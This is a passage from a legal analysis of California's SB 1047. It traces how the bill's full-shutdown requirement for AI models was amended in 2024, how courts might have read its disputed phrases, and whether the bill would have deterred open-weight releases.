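The June changes therefore both eased and tightened the rules for open-weight developers. The definition no longer included derivatives that a developer did not control, but the shutdown requirement now applied to every covered model, including those that had passed all their safety tests. Under the earlier drafts, the breadth of the definition did not matter to a developer with a harmless model. From 20 June, the definition's wording determined whether that developer could lawfully publish the weights.

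When the committee removed the exemption, it also removed the words "and until," leaving a duty that developers had to meet "before" initial training. The committee did not explain whether the duty was meant to continue afterwards. The deletion allowed the argument that developers needed the capability only at the start of training, though there is no sign that the committee intended this.

Developers also gained some discretion over when to use the shutdown capability. The safety protocol now had to describe the conditions under which the developer "would enact" a full shutdown, instead of the conditions that "would require" one.

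### August: control applies to the original model too

The Assembly Judiciary Committee passed the bill on 2 July, according to the law firm Foley & Lardner (2024), and a new version appeared the next day. The next committee approval came on 15 August, according to the bill's legislative history, and further versions followed on 19 and 22 August.

By 22 August, the definition had changed in two ways. "Controlled by a developer" now applied to the covered model as well as its derivatives, and "any of the following" had become "all of the following". The Legislature made no further changes to the definition before the final votes, and the enrolled bill of 3 September has the same wording.

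The definition most likely changed in the 19 August version, because that version came straight after the largest package of late amendments, but it may instead have changed on 3 July or 22 August. The *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* explains that the package replaced the Frontier Model Division, a proposed state regulator, with public reporting requirements, and introduced the familiar legal standard of "reasonable care". Thezvi's *Guide to SB 1047* attributes many of the amendments to the AI company Anthropic, but this does not show that Anthropic asked for the new shutdown wording.

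The qualifier was probably added to make the definition match the privacy committee's claim in June that developers had to be able to shut down only the models they controlled. It also removed the best textual argument for including downloaded copies, which was that the phrase "a covered model" had no limit.

The change from "any" to "all" made the duty stricter in another respect. Under the June text, a developer that could stop only one item on the list, such as training, could have argued that it had a full shutdown capability. Under the August text, it had to be able to stop training and, if it controlled them, the covered model and the derivatives.

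The duty to consider disruption to critical infrastructure was also new since June, but it did not add any copies to the definition.

### Four copies under each definition

In the earlier example, a company trained a $200 million model using 2 × 10^26 operations. Here, the company has no exemption and publishes the weights under a standard open licence. It runs one copy on its own servers and another on servers it rents from a cloud provider. A stranger who runs a software firm downloads the model to the firm's machines, keeps one copy unchanged, and fine-tunes another using 1.5 × 10^25 operations at a cost of $15 million.

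| Copy | February to May | 5 June | 20 June | 22 August and 3 September |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company's copy on its own servers | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Company's copy on rented servers | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Stranger's unchanged download | Disputed | Not covered | Disputed | Not covered |
| Stranger's fine-tuned download | Disputed | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

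The table assumes that "any of the following" in the 20 June text meant each item on the list.

Every version of the definition covered the company's copies. Until June, it expressly included devices that someone else provided by agreement, which includes rented servers. The 20 June rewrite dropped those words, but the company still controls a copy that it can start and stop through its cloud account.

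Whether the early drafts covered the stranger's two copies is disputed, because "a person" could mean anyone or only the party carrying out the shutdown. The 5 June definition excluded both copies because the firm's machines belonged to neither the original developer nor a cluster operator. The open licence would have excluded them even if the stranger had rented machines from a cluster operator.

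Under the 20 June text, the shutdown duty could apply differently to fine-tuned and unchanged downloads. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so a fine-tuned download is most naturally a derivative, and the duty reached only derivatives that the developer controlled. An unchanged download was also a derivative by definition, but because it was identical to the original, a critic could argue that it was "a covered model" too and that the developer had to be able to shut it down. The June text would therefore have given developers reason to worry mainly about exact copies of their models.

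In the final text, neither download is covered unless "controlled", which the bill did not define, extends to a copy on a stranger's machine.

The results would differ if the stranger had used more compute for fine-tuning, such as 4 × 10^25 operations, or 20% of the original training compute. The new version would still have been a derivative under the 5 June text, which set the limit at 25%. The 20 June text replaced that percentage with a fixed threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations, so the stranger's version would have been a new covered model, and the stranger, as its developer, would have needed the capability to shut it down.

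## Three disputed phrases and how a court might have read them

Critics and supporters of SB 1047 disagreed about whether the shutdown duty extended to copies of a model on other people's machines. The answer depended on the phrase "a person" until June, on "a discretionary basis" for about two weeks in June, and on "a covered model" for most of the summer. The critics had a reasonable argument about "a person" and "a covered model", but the narrower reading of both was probably better.

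Courts interpret laws that have passed, so the question is what a California judge would have decided if the governor had signed each version. In a letter to Senator Wiener, Andreessen Horowitz (2024), a venture capital firm that opposed the bill, summarized how judges interpret a law. They start with the ordinary meaning of the words. If that leaves doubt, they look at the context, the law's purpose and the record of how the legislature wrote it. They also prefer a reading that gives every phrase some effect.

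The firm added that companies would hold back while waiting for courts to settle the unclear terms. A reading that courts would probably have rejected could therefore still have worried a company about to publish an expensive model.

### "A person", February to June

The early definition covered the computers of "a person". Critics could take that phrase to mean anyone, while supporters took it to mean whoever had to carry out the shutdown.

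Wording elsewhere in the draft supported the critics' broad reading. The February text would have required developers to stop weights from escaping "from the developer's custody". The drafters evidently knew how to refer to the developer, and courts often assume that different words have different meanings. The broad reading also fit the purpose of an emergency shutdown, because a dangerous model remains dangerous if most of its copies keep running.

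Under the broad reading, the words "custody, control, or possession" would limit almost nothing. A critic could answer that they would still have excluded government computers, because the bill defined "person" to include only individuals and nongovernmental bodies. But this would have been a strange way to exempt governments, and nothing else in the definition suggests that the drafters intended to do so.

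The end of the definition favours the supporters' reading. It included any computer "remotely provided by agreement", such as a rented server. Those words would be redundant if the definition already covered everyone's machines, because a rented server is always in its owner's possession. But they were needed to stop a developer from leaving out the servers it rented if the definition covered only one party's machines.

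The drafters' choice of "a person" also has a simple explanation. Computing cluster operators had their own shutdown duty, so the definition needed a term that covered both them and developers. When the legislature replaced "a person" on 5 June, it named exactly those two parties.

Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who defended the bill, thought the shutdown duty covered only copies the developer controlled. In *Q and A on Proposed SB 1047*, written about the spring text, he called it a misconception that the bill targeted open weights, partly because developers did not need to be able to shut down copies outside their control. He also listed this limit among the bill's weaknesses, since a shutdown that left other people's copies running would do less for safety. He was arguing against the bill's critics, but he is unlikely to have invented a limit he considered a flaw.

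Brookings went further, writing that the versions before 20 June had "unambiguously" required developer control. That is roughly true of the 5 June text but too strong for the earlier ones, whose definition of full shutdown did not include the word "developer".

The 5 June amendment doesn't settle what the old wording meant. In *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, Mowshowitz (writing as thezvi) took it as confirmation of his reading. But legislatures amend bills to change their meaning as well as to clarify it, so a critic could just as well have taken the new wording as an admission that the old wording was too broad.

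### "On a discretionary basis", 5 to 20 June

The 5 June definition already left out private machines, so the new licence exclusion mattered mainly when somebody ran a downloaded copy on a cluster operator's machines. Whether the exclusion applied depended largely on what granting a licence "on a discretionary basis" meant.

The more sensible reading is that a licence is discretionary if the licensor decides who may have it. Every open release is also discretionary in the sense that nobody forces a developer to publish, but if the word meant that, the exclusion would have covered almost nothing, and a court would have looked for another reading.

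Meta released Llama 3 in April 2024 under a licence that is a good test because it was more restrictive than an ordinary open-source licence. Users had to follow Meta's acceptable-use policy and could not use the model to improve competing language models. These conditions would not have affected the exclusion, which depended on how the user got the licence rather than what it allowed. Most people got it by accepting the terms. Llama 3 was too small to be a covered model, but if Meta had released a larger model on the same terms, an ordinary company's copy on rented servers would have fallen outside the definition.

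Under the licence, a company had to ask Meta for permission if its products had more than 700 million monthly users when the model came out. Meta could grant or refuse permission "in its sole discretion". The exclusion would not have applied to a copy held with that permission.

Downloads that need approval are harder to classify. Suppose a developer requires people to fill in a form before downloading the weights. If software approves everyone who completes it, the developer isn't choosing between users, and the exclusion applies. If employees read each request and reject some, the licence is discretionary, even though every successful applicant gets the same terms. If the form automatically rejects applicants from certain countries, the exclusion probably still applies, because the developer is following a fixed rule, but the bill gave no guidance on this.

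Perversely, a developer that checked its users carefully before giving them a dangerous model could therefore have had a wider shutdown duty than one that gave the weights to everybody.

A critic could also have argued that a fine-tuned download in a data centre might still have counted, because the exclusion mentioned only "a covered model" while the definition mentioned copies and derivatives as well. This argument is weak because every download is a copy, so an exclusion for licensed users that left out copies would have been useless.

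Even where the exclusion did not apply, the 5 June text probably did not prevent an open release. The remaining copies were on cluster operators' machines, which the operators could switch off. The most natural reading is that the developer and the operator each had to be able to stop the copies on their own machines. The text would have amounted to a ban only if the developer also had to be able to stop copies in another company's data centre. The wording allowed that reading, because the definition listed both parties' machines without saying who had to be able to stop the copies on each.

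thezvi dismissed any remaining concern about open weights as "Obvious Nonsense". He was right about ordinary open releases, though less clearly about models that developers offered only to approved applicants. In any case, the legislature replaced the wording he was praising about two weeks later.

### "A covered model", 20 June to August

The 20 June text required a developer to be able to shut down derivatives only if it controlled them, but put no such limit on "a covered model". Critics therefore argued that the developer had to be able to stop a covered model wherever it was running.

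The bill's history gave them some support. The committee that rewrote the definition removed both the reference to the developer's machines and the exclusion for open licences. Courts often take a deletion as a sign that the legislature did not want the deleted rule.

The best reply is that an unmodified copy was a derivative. If it also counted as "a covered model", the limit on derivatives would have had no effect on unmodified copies. A developer would have needed a way to shut down a stranger's unmodified copy, but not the same copy after the stranger had fine-tuned it to remove its safeguards. It is hard to see why a legislature would want that.

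Part of the disagreement is about whether a model is a list of numbers or a system that runs on particular machines. On the first view, every copy is the same model, so stopping the model means stopping all of them. On the second, a person who downloads a copy has a different model from the developer's. The bill fits the second view better, because it defined an artificial intelligence model as an "engineered or machine-based system" and treated an exact copy as separate from the original.

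Other duties in the June text support the same reading. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection required developers to prevent unauthorized access to "the covered model" and to derivatives they controlled. The committee can't have expected a developer to guard a copy on a stranger's laptop, so "the covered model" must here have meant the developer's own copy. But the rule against releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk applied to covered models and derivatives without mentioning control. The committee seems to have used "controlled" for duties that a developer could carry out only on its own copies, and omitted it from duties about the decision to release.

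A judge who still found the text unclear would have turned to the committee's analysis, which limited the duty to models that developers "themselves control". This is good evidence because the committee wrote the amendment and explained it in the same document. But the committee's more detailed explanation weakens it by mentioning only the exclusion of derivatives outside the developer's control, which leaves the same gap as the text.

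Brookings judged the bill's midsummer text ambiguous, so it did not treat Fei-Fei Li's complaint about the kill switch as a clear misrepresentation, though it criticized other claims about the bill.

### Wiener's letter of 1 July

Eleven days after the new wording appeared, Wiener (2024) wrote a letter rejecting the claim that the bill would effectively ban open-source releases. He addressed the letter, *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, to Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) and Y Combinator, a company that funds and advises startups.

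He called "kill switch" an evocative but misleading name. He wrote that the shutdown provision applied only to models within the developer's control, not to open-source models that the developer no longer controlled. The committee had given the same reading in June.

He also wrote that this had always been his intent, and that he believed the bill had never required developers to keep the ability to shut down derivatives they no longer controlled. His account is plausible, but it would have carried little weight in court, because California judges generally look for what the legislature as a whole intended rather than how one member describes his own aims. His statement about earlier versions also concerned only derivatives, so it did not answer the argument that a download might count as "a covered model".

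Wiener's least convincing claim was that the recent amendments had made the limit "crystal clear". The 5 June text came fairly close, but the 20 June text introduced a new gap. He said the duty ended once a model "has left a developer's possession", which was not the test in the bill. A developer that publishes its weights still possesses its own file but loses control over the copies other people make.

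He did ask both firms to suggest better wording wherever they found the bill unclear.

### Andreessen Horowitz's reply of 2 August

Jaikumar Ramaswamy, the chief legal officer of Andreessen Horowitz, replied for the firm. He quoted Wiener's statement that the duty applied only to models within the developer's control and called it inaccurate. He argued that the duty applied to all covered models and that the developer's control mattered only for derivatives.

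The firm accurately described where the qualifier appeared, but it did not mention that the bill defined an unmodified copy as a derivative, which was the main obstacle to the firm's reading of the shutdown clause. It evidently knew the definition, because elsewhere in the letter it quoted the next item in it, about modified copies, to argue that the bill would affect startups.

The firm then objected that developers needed the shutdown capability before training. It said they could not know in advance whether a model would be covered, so they would have to build a kill switch into every model. This objection would have been stronger before 5 June, when a model could be covered because of how well it performed. By August, coverage depended on the amount of computing power and its cost at the start of training. A company would normally know if it was about to spend more than $100 million on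 computing.

It also compared kill switches to backdoors in encryption, which hackers can exploit as easily as regulators can. That is a serious concern if a developer has to put a remote switch into software it distributes, but much less so for a hosted model, because the developer can already turn off its own servers. The comparison therefore depended on the firm's claim that the duty extended to other people's copies.

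The firm predicted that developers would leave California rather than choose between vulnerable models and large fines. Wiener had already argued that moving would not help, because the bill would apply to any developer doing business in the state. The firm replied that the bill's text did not mention doing business in California.

Wiener had written that amendments had added protections for open source, and the firm answered that the bill contained none. The firm had a point about the shutdown definition, because the exclusion for open licences had been a specific protection and was no longer in the bill.

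### Whether the law can require the impossible

Section 3531 of California's Civil Code contains the maxim that "the law never requires impossibilities". This seems to offer open-weight developers an easy defence. They could argue that if nobody can shut down a stranger's copy, a court should not read the bill as requiring it.

But even the broad reading would not have required anything impossible, since a developer could have complied by keeping its weights private. Critics made the same point when they called the clause a ban, and a judge might have decided that the legislature had made shutdown capability a condition of release. The maxim would have been more useful to a developer whose weights had been stolen, because that developer could not have complied after the theft.

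California's Supreme Court has also limited what the maxim can do. In *National Shooting Sports Foundation v. State of California* (2018), a gun industry group challenged a law that required new semi-automatic pistols to stamp identifying marks on cartridge cases, arguing that manufacturers could not make such a pistol. The court held that impossibility can help judges interpret a law and can occasionally excuse someone from complying with it, but does not allow judges to strike the law down.

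An open-weight developer could therefore have cited the maxim to support the narrow reading of an ambiguous phrase. If the court had still adopted the broad reading, the maxim would probably not have protected a developer that had chosen to publish.

### Whether the duty continued after training

From 20 June, developers could also have argued that they needed the shutdown capability only before training and could lawfully lose part of it later by publishing the weights.

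*SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, the supporters' guide to the August text, described a list of duties, including the shutdown requirement, as applying "prior to and during training". If the shutdown requirement applied only then, it would have ended before a normal release.

The rest of the bill makes this reading unlikely. The same list required developers to review their safety protocol every year, which they could not finish before training began. Another provision in the June text required them to reassess each year the "capabilities" they had implemented under that section, and the shutdown requirement was a duty to implement a "capability". The definition of full shutdown also included stopping derivatives, which do not exist until there is a trained model to copy. A court would probably have decided that the shutdown duty continued as long as the developer was running the model.

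A continuing shutdown duty doesn't help the critics by itself, because a developer could publish the weights and still shut down its own copies. Timing would have mattered only if a court had first accepted the broad reading of "a covered model", and in that case a defence based on timing would have been weak.

### How reasonable the critics' reading was in each period

Under the bill's text from February to 4 June, it was reasonable, but probably wrong, to read "a person" as covering more than the party carrying out the shutdown. The words about rented servers and the need to include cluster operators both suggest the narrower meaning. But the definition did not state that limit, so a lawyer would have been right to warn a client about it. Calling the clause a ban on all large open models was still an exaggeration, because a developer could avoid the duty by showing that its model lacked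 hazardous capabilities.

**From 5 to 19 June, the critics' reading was unreasonable for ordinary open releases.** The definition left out private machines, and the exclusion covered most openly licensed copies in data centres. The critics had an arguable case only for selectively licensed models, and even then they had to assume that the developer was responsible for a cluster operator's machines.

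From 20 June until the August amendment, the critics' argument was reasonable but weaker than they suggested. The definition of a derivative and the committee's explanation would probably have persuaded a court to exclude downloads. But with the exemption for harmless models gone, a company that had spent hundreds of millions of dollars on a model would have had good reason to ask for clearer wording before publishing the weights. Andreessen Horowitz identified a real defect in the text but overstated its consequences.

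From 22 August at the latest, it was unreasonable to read the shutdown requirement as a ban on open weights, because the legislature had now applied "controlled by a developer" to covered models as well. Two minor arguments for that reading remained. Since the definition used "a developer" rather than "the developer", it could literally include a copy that a rival AI developer had downloaded and was running. But other duties in the bill referred to models controlled by "the developer", and a judge would almost certainly have read the definition the same way. A critic could also have argued that a developer controls a copy if it can cancel the user's licence. Even if a court had agreed, a developer could still have published its weights under a licence it could not cancel.

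## Whether other people's copies could still have been switched off

Critics also feared that the developer or the state could disable a start-up's downloaded copy of a model after the start-up had built a product on it. SB 1047 gave neither of them a way to do that on the start-up's own machines. For rented hardware, the bill required operators of very large data centres to be able to switch off the machines used by their biggest customers. However, few start-ups would have been big enough for this to apply to them, and the bill did not specify when operators should use the switch.

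### Fei-Fei Li's argument

Fei-Fei Li wrote in *‘The Godmother of AI’ says California’s well-intended AI bill will harm the…* (Fortune, 6 August 2024) that the bill would require every model over a certain threshold to include a "kill switch" that could shut it down at any time. She argued that developers would hesitate to write code and collaborate if they worried that the programs they downloaded "will be deleted". She also expected students and academic researchers to suffer, because they have less computing power and data than large companies and rely on models that others release.

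Her argument holds even if nobody ever uses the switch. Suppose a start-up spends a year adapting an open model to read X-rays. If the model might stop working for reasons unrelated to the start-up, investors may not fund the product and hospitals may not buy it. One of the main attractions of open weights is that the supplier can't take the model away, and a built-in switch would end that. Developers could therefore obey the law and still damage open-source work, whereas the argument for an effective ban depends on compliance being impossible.

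No clause required the switch to be part of the model, and a full shutdown meant stopping a model from operating, not deleting it. The July version of the bill, current when Li wrote, mentioned deletion, but as something a court could order.

Li also overstated the immediate effect on students, since every open-weight model they could download in 2024 was below the threshold. She acknowledged that universities' own models were also too small to be covered, but warned that greater public investment could change that. Such investment would have made some universities developers with duties under the bill, which is a different problem from losing a downloaded model.

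### What the replies left out

Gary Marcus, a professor emeritus at New York University who favoured the bill, answered Li in an open letter. He wrote that, as he understood the latest version, the kill-switch requirement did not apply to open-source models once they were out of the original developer's control. He was right to hedge, because the definition probably still had the gap it had in the summer, but his reading was the better one and the August amendments confirmed it.

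Marcus discussed only the developer's duty, but a start-up that loses its model has the same problem whether the developer, the company it rents servers from or a judge is responsible.

In June, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection gave an assurance that downloads would contain no "immutable" kill switch. That was accurate about the downloaded file, but the committee's amendments also required the companies that own the largest data centres to have a switch of their own. Those companies could turn off a machine running someone else's copy of a model, even if the model's file contained no switch.

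### The cluster operators' duty

Section 22604 of the bill applied to anyone operating a computing cluster, defined as a set of machines that could be used to train AI, had data-centre connections faster than 100 gigabits per second, and could theoretically perform at least 10^20 operations per second. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip in 2024, performs about 10^15 operations per second at the precision often used for training. A cluster would have needed roughly 100,000 of them to qualify, or perhaps half as many if a court had counted faster, less precise arithmetic. Most university computer rooms and small cloud companies would have been far below that size.

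The duty on data-centre operators covered only their customers, so it did not affect a start-up that ran a model on its own machines. In a large enough data centre, it applied once a customer used enough computing power to train a covered model. The customer did not have to train one, so using that much computing power to run a model for the public might also have counted.

From then on, the operator had to be able to shut down every machine the customer was using for models under the customer's control, whatever the models' size. If a customer crossed the threshold while training a giant model, those machines could have included some running a small open model.

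The bill did not specify a period for counting a customer's use. The table shows how long different customers would take to reach the threshold if all their use counted. The figures are for chips that each perform 10^15 operations per second, run constantly at full speed and cost $3 an hour to rent. There are two possible thresholds because a company could create a covered model either by training one from scratch or by heavily fine-tuning an existing one.

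| Chips rented | Time to reach the line for training from scratch | Time to reach the line for fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 59 years | 15 years |
| 1,000 | 3.8 years | 11 months |
| 10,000 | 4.6 months | 5 weeks |

Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips for Kimi K3, so a start-up serving even a very large open model to a modest number of users would be far below both thresholds. A company that needed 10,000 chips to serve its users could exceed both within months.

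Even that company might not have triggered the duty. If a customer repeatedly used enough computing power to train a covered model, the operator would have had to repeat its identity checks "prior to each utilization". This suggests the legislature had in mind separate jobs, such as training runs, rather than the total of years of ordinary use. But the wording is loose, and a cautious operator might have applied the rule to all its largest customers.

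Little would have changed in practice for a start-up covered by the rule. Cloud companies can already turn off their own machines, and some reserve the right to cut off customers immediately. The rule would mainly have stopped operators from giving up that power, for instance by renting out hardware that only the customer could turn off. An operator that violated the section would have faced a fine of up to $50,000 the first time and $100,000 after that, with a limit of $10 million for related violations. The section required operators to be able to shut a customer down, so they could not have been fined under that requirement merely for refusing to do so.

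The June rewrite narrowed the developer's shutdown duty in most respects but widened the operator's. The 5 June version had limited the operator's duty to emergencies and exempted copies under ordinary open licences. The committee removed both limits and required operators to be able to shut down the customer's machines, regardless of how the customer had obtained its model.

Descriptions of the bill often left out this part of the duty. The committee's summary mentioned only machines used to train a covered model, although its amendment also included machines used to operate models. The supporters' *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* described the section as a set of rules for checking customers' identities and plans, and omitted the shutdown capability. Foley & Lardner included it in its summary of the July text, as did Orrick's *California Looks to Regulate Cutting-Edge Frontier AI Models*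 (2024). Li did not mention it, though it would have supported her argument better than the developer's duty did.

### Court orders to shut down or delete a model

Under the June text, the attorney general could ask a court to order a full shutdown or the deletion of a covered model and its weights. The committee explained that these remedies were available only in response to harm or an imminent threat to public safety.

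The July text also listed orders to modify, shut down or delete a model, and Foley & Lardner noted that courts could grant other relief. According to Orrick, the listed orders applied to covered models and derivatives "controlled by developers". So deletion was possible when Li wrote, but it was aimed at the developer's copies.

The final text dropped the list and allowed injunctions, formal rulings on people's legal rights, and anything else the court considered appropriate. A judge could probably still have ordered a developer to delete a dangerous model, because an injunction can require deletion even if the law doesn't mention it.

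A court order against a developer would not normally have bound strangers who held copies. Such an order can generally bind only the parties to the case, the people who work for them, and anyone who knowingly helps them disobey. That leaves out someone who downloaded the weights months earlier and has no connection to the developer. The bill also allowed courts to hold affiliated companies jointly liable if they had structured themselves to avoid liability, but downloading a model does not make someone an affiliate.

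The attorney general also could not easily have sued the stranger directly, because a lawsuit required a violation of the bill and a person who only downloaded and ran a model had no safety duties to violate. According to the supporters' summary, only developers and cluster operators had obligations, apart from whistleblower rules for contractors. The auditors that developers hired could also be fined. A stranger who fine-tuned the model heavily enough to become a developer could have been sued for breaking their own duties as a developer.

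A court order could still have affected other people's copies indirectly. A court might have ordered the developer to close its download page or cancel any licences it had the right to cancel. A large host that depended on a negotiated agreement, as some hosts of Kimi K3 do, might then have had to stop offering the model. Users with a licence the developer could not cancel would have been unaffected.

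The attorney general could also have sued a cluster operator that lacked the required switch. The obvious remedy would have been an order to install one. The general wording on appropriate relief left some room to ask for more, such as an order to shut down a particular customer, but a judge would have had little reason to punish a customer for the operator's violation.

Declaring a state of emergency was probably a more realistic way to shut down a stranger's copy. The June text required the Frontier Model Division, the proposed state regulator, to describe AI incidents that might justify declaring an emergency and the actions the governor could then order, which might have included switching off machines in a data centre. But the governor's emergency powers came from other laws, and the committee's text specified that the guidance would not limit or change them. The August amendments removed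 the division and left those powers as they were. The bill would mainly have helped by making sure that large operators could carry out such an order quickly.

### Having a switch and having to use it

SB 1047's shutdown clause required a developer to be able to shut down its model, but let the developer set the conditions for a shutdown in its safety protocol.

Another provision required the developer to make sure that the protocol was "implemented as written". If a developer promised in its protocol to shut down its model after a certain kind of accident, that promise could therefore have been legally binding.

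The developer could choose narrow conditions for a shutdown and revise them later. The final text required it to publish its protocol, with redactions for public safety, trade secrets and legally confidential information, and to publish any important changes within 30 days. A company building on the developer's hosted service might have been able to check the conditions before relying on it, but those conditions would not have affected downloaded copies.

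The developer could also have had to stop running a model for a reason outside its protocol. The bill prohibited it from using a covered model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, except for limited purposes such as testing. If it discovered such a risk after launch, it would have had to fix the problem or close its service, but neither would have switched off other people's copies.

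Cluster operators did not have to write down conditions for a shutdown. After the emergency wording was removed, the section had no rule on when an operator should use its switch, so that decision would have depended mostly on the operator's contracts with customers and on other laws.

### The critical-infrastructure provision

After the June rewrite, the legislature added a duty that gave some protection to people who depended on a model. When shutting down the model or "particular" derivatives, the developer had to consider the effects on critical infrastructure, but only "as appropriate". The legislature defined critical infrastructure as systems whose failure would have a debilitating effect on security, the economy, public health or safety in the state.

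A developer might host a public chatbot and a separate fine-tuned version that helps a water company manage its pumps. If the chatbot became dangerous, the developer could shut it down at once but give the water company time to switch to manual control. The bill's reference to "particular" derivatives suggests that the legislature expected developers to consider such versions separately.

This provision doesn't show that the shutdown duty extended to models inside other people's systems, although a critic could have argued that it did. A water company can depend on a model that runs entirely on the developer's servers, so the provision makes sense even if the duty didn't cover anyone else's copies.

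The safeguard was weak in any case, because the developer had to consider the disruption but did not have to prevent it, give notice or pay compensation. The start-up with the X-ray product would have had no protection unless a shutdown threatened something as serious as public health across the state.

The provision also applied only to developers, so a cluster operator could have switched off a customer's machines without considering what depended on them. Yet an operator was more likely than a developer to be hosting somebody else's open model. Extending the provision to operators would have addressed part of Li's concern.

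Businesses that used a developer's hosted service were the most exposed to a shutdown, because the developer could cut them off at any time. This risk existed without SB 1047, and downloading an open model was one of the few ways to avoid it.

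## Whether the bill's safety duties would have deterred open release

Even with the shutdown clause corrected, SB 1047 could have discouraged companies from publishing weights, because its other safety duties would have made developers partly responsible for what strangers did with copies of their models. Those duties would have blocked the open release of a model that became seriously dangerous once somebody removed its safeguards, and would have added testing and paperwork for a harmless one. The deterrent would have mattered most for models in between, where a company could not predict how a court would rule. But the leading open-weight models of 2024 and 2025 were all too small for the duties to apply.

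### Duties that followed a released model

In both the June and final texts of SB 1047, the duties about releasing a model were not limited to copies the developer controlled.

The bill required a developer to take reasonable care to prevent its covered model and the model's derivatives from posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm, whoever was running them. Reasonable care, the usual standard in negligence law, means what a sensible person would do in the same position. The developer also had to explain in its safety protocol how its tests dealt with "post-training modifications", which the bill defined to include fine-tuning and removing safeguards. A company that planned to publish weights would therefore have had to find out how dangerous the model was without its safeguards.

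Before releasing a model, the developer had to take reasonable care to add "appropriate safeguards" against critical harm from the model or its derivatives. The bill did not specify which safeguards were appropriate, but a court would probably have given an open-weight developer little credit for training its model to refuse dangerous requests, because the developer would have known that users could undo that training.

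The bill also required developers to take reasonable care that a model's actions, and any critical harm they caused, could be traced back to the model. Hosted services can often do this from their logs. Someone who runs downloaded weights controls the logs and can remove most markers the developer adds. But the duty applied only "to the extent reasonably possible", and it required linking harm to a model, not identifying the user. This would have been the easiest release duty for open-weight developers to meet.

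The strictest duty barred developers from releasing a covered model if there was still an unreasonable risk that the model or a derivative would cause or materially enable a critical harm. This applied even if the developer had been careful.

The ban did not mention open weights, but it would have affected open-weight models more than hosted ones. Suppose tests show that a model could substantially help someone attack a power grid once its refusals are removed. A company hosting the model could watch for suspicious requests and withdraw the model, but it could do neither for downloaded copies. The ban might therefore have allowed the company to host the model but not to release its weights.

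The bill would also have required developers to hire an outside auditor every year from 2026, and to send the attorney general an annual statement of compliance for as long as the model remained in public use. A developer could have ended the reporting duty for a hosted model by closing the service, but for published weights it might have lasted as long as people kept using them.

### The critics' case

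Technology journalist Timothy B. Lee accepted that the shutdown duty covered only copies a developer controlled. He objected to the bill's duties over derivatives in *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models*, written for Understanding AI in late July 2024. At the time, the bill required "reasonable assurance" that derivatives would not pose an unreasonable risk. Meta had trained its Llama models to refuse to help with cyberattacks and bomb-making, but it probably could not stop people from removing those refusals through fine-tuning. Lee thought Meta's only way to comply might be to keep its weights private.

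He compared AI models to trucks, which people can fill with fertilizer and fuel to make a bomb. If truck makers had to certify that nobody would do this, they might be unable to sell trucks. He pointed out that a model that helps attackers find weaknesses in software can also help defenders fix them. He was unsure whether a developer could use that benefit to argue that a risk was reasonable.

Lee wrote that if one plausible reading of a law exposes a company to millions of dollars in liability, its lawyers will tell it to be cautious. This is the critics' best point, because the risk of a lawsuit can deter a company such as Meta even if it would probably win.

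Dean Ball, a policy writer who had opposed the bill since its introduction, made a similar case after the August amendments in Hyperdimensional's *SB 1047 is Amended*. He feared that courts would in practice hold developers strictly liable, making them pay for harm no matter how careful they had been. He noted that users could already trick nearly every model into giving instructions for a cyberattack, depending on how precise the instructions had to be. He also objected that the bill ignored trade-offs, since making a model harder to misuse after fine-tuning might make it less useful.

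Ball also worried about the annual compliance statement, in which a developer had to assess the risk that its safety protocol would not be enough. He thought this amounted to making open-weight developers admit every year that their models were less secure than closed ones, and that others could use the admission against them. He called the bill "a kind of purgatory" for open models. But he also wrote that if AI became as dangerous as the bill's supporters feared, the amended bill would be among the lightest ways to deal with it.

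Meta was the company most likely to be affected. One of its executives wrote to Senator Wiener that the bill placed "unrealistic obligations on open source providers" and required companies to meet standards that did not exist, according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*.

*California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate* (Goldman, 2024) reported a somewhat different concern from Yacine Jernite, a researcher at Hugging Face. Jernite supported the aim of making developers more accountable but said the bill overlooked models trained by public bodies, charities and groups of researchers, which help scientists and regulators understand the technology. These groups had no large legal departments, so the duties could have been harder for them than for Meta, but their models were far below the thresholds. BLOOM, a 2022 model from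 a research coalition that Hugging Face coordinated, took roughly 4 × 10^23 operations to train, or 0.4% of the amount needed for coverage.

Hugging Face and two other open-source organizations also argued in a letter of 8 August (Mozilla, 2024) that developers could not responsibly certify how other people would use their models, just as the maker of a word processor could not promise that nobody would use it to write a ransom note. They particularly objected to having to identify in advance tests that would give reasonable assurance about derivative models.

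The August amendments partly addressed this concern. According to the *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, developers no longer had to specify their tests before training, only to record them before release, and "reasonable care" replaced "reasonable assurance". The new standard also weakened Lee's argument, because Meta would no longer have had to give an assurance about every altered copy. But Meta would still have had to decide whether releasing a model met the standard of reasonable care, knowing that others could remove the safeguards.

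### What a developer would have had to do wrong

The business coalition opposing the bill went further than Lee or Ball. On 23 August, the California Chamber of Commerce's *Floor Alert* (2024) claimed that developers would be liable for "any potential harm" from a model built on theirs, regardless of what others had done to it. Its example was someone fine-tuning a model on data about chemical, biological or nuclear weapons that the original developer had never used.

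This was wrong about the final text. A developer was not liable just because somebody had misused a derivative. The attorney general had to show that the developer had violated the bill, which for the duties of care meant showing that it had been careless. The definition of critical harm also excluded several kinds of harm:

- Harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably get from public sources did not count. Other covered models were not valid sources for this purpose, so a developer could not defend itself by pointing to another large model that gave the same answer.
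- Harm from a covered model combined with other software did not count if the model had not materially contributed to the software's ability to cause it.
- Harm did not count unless the developer's creation, storage, use or release of a model had caused or materially enabled it. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* explained that judges would often ask whether the attacker could have done the same thing without the developer's help.

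In the Chamber's example, the outcome would have depended on how much the original model contributed. If the fine-tuner supplied the dangerous knowledge and could have used a much smaller model instead, the developer's release did not materially enable the attack. If only a covered model was capable enough to use the data, the release probably did. The court would then have asked whether the developer had tested for this kind of misuse and whether a sensible company would have published the weights after seeing the test results.

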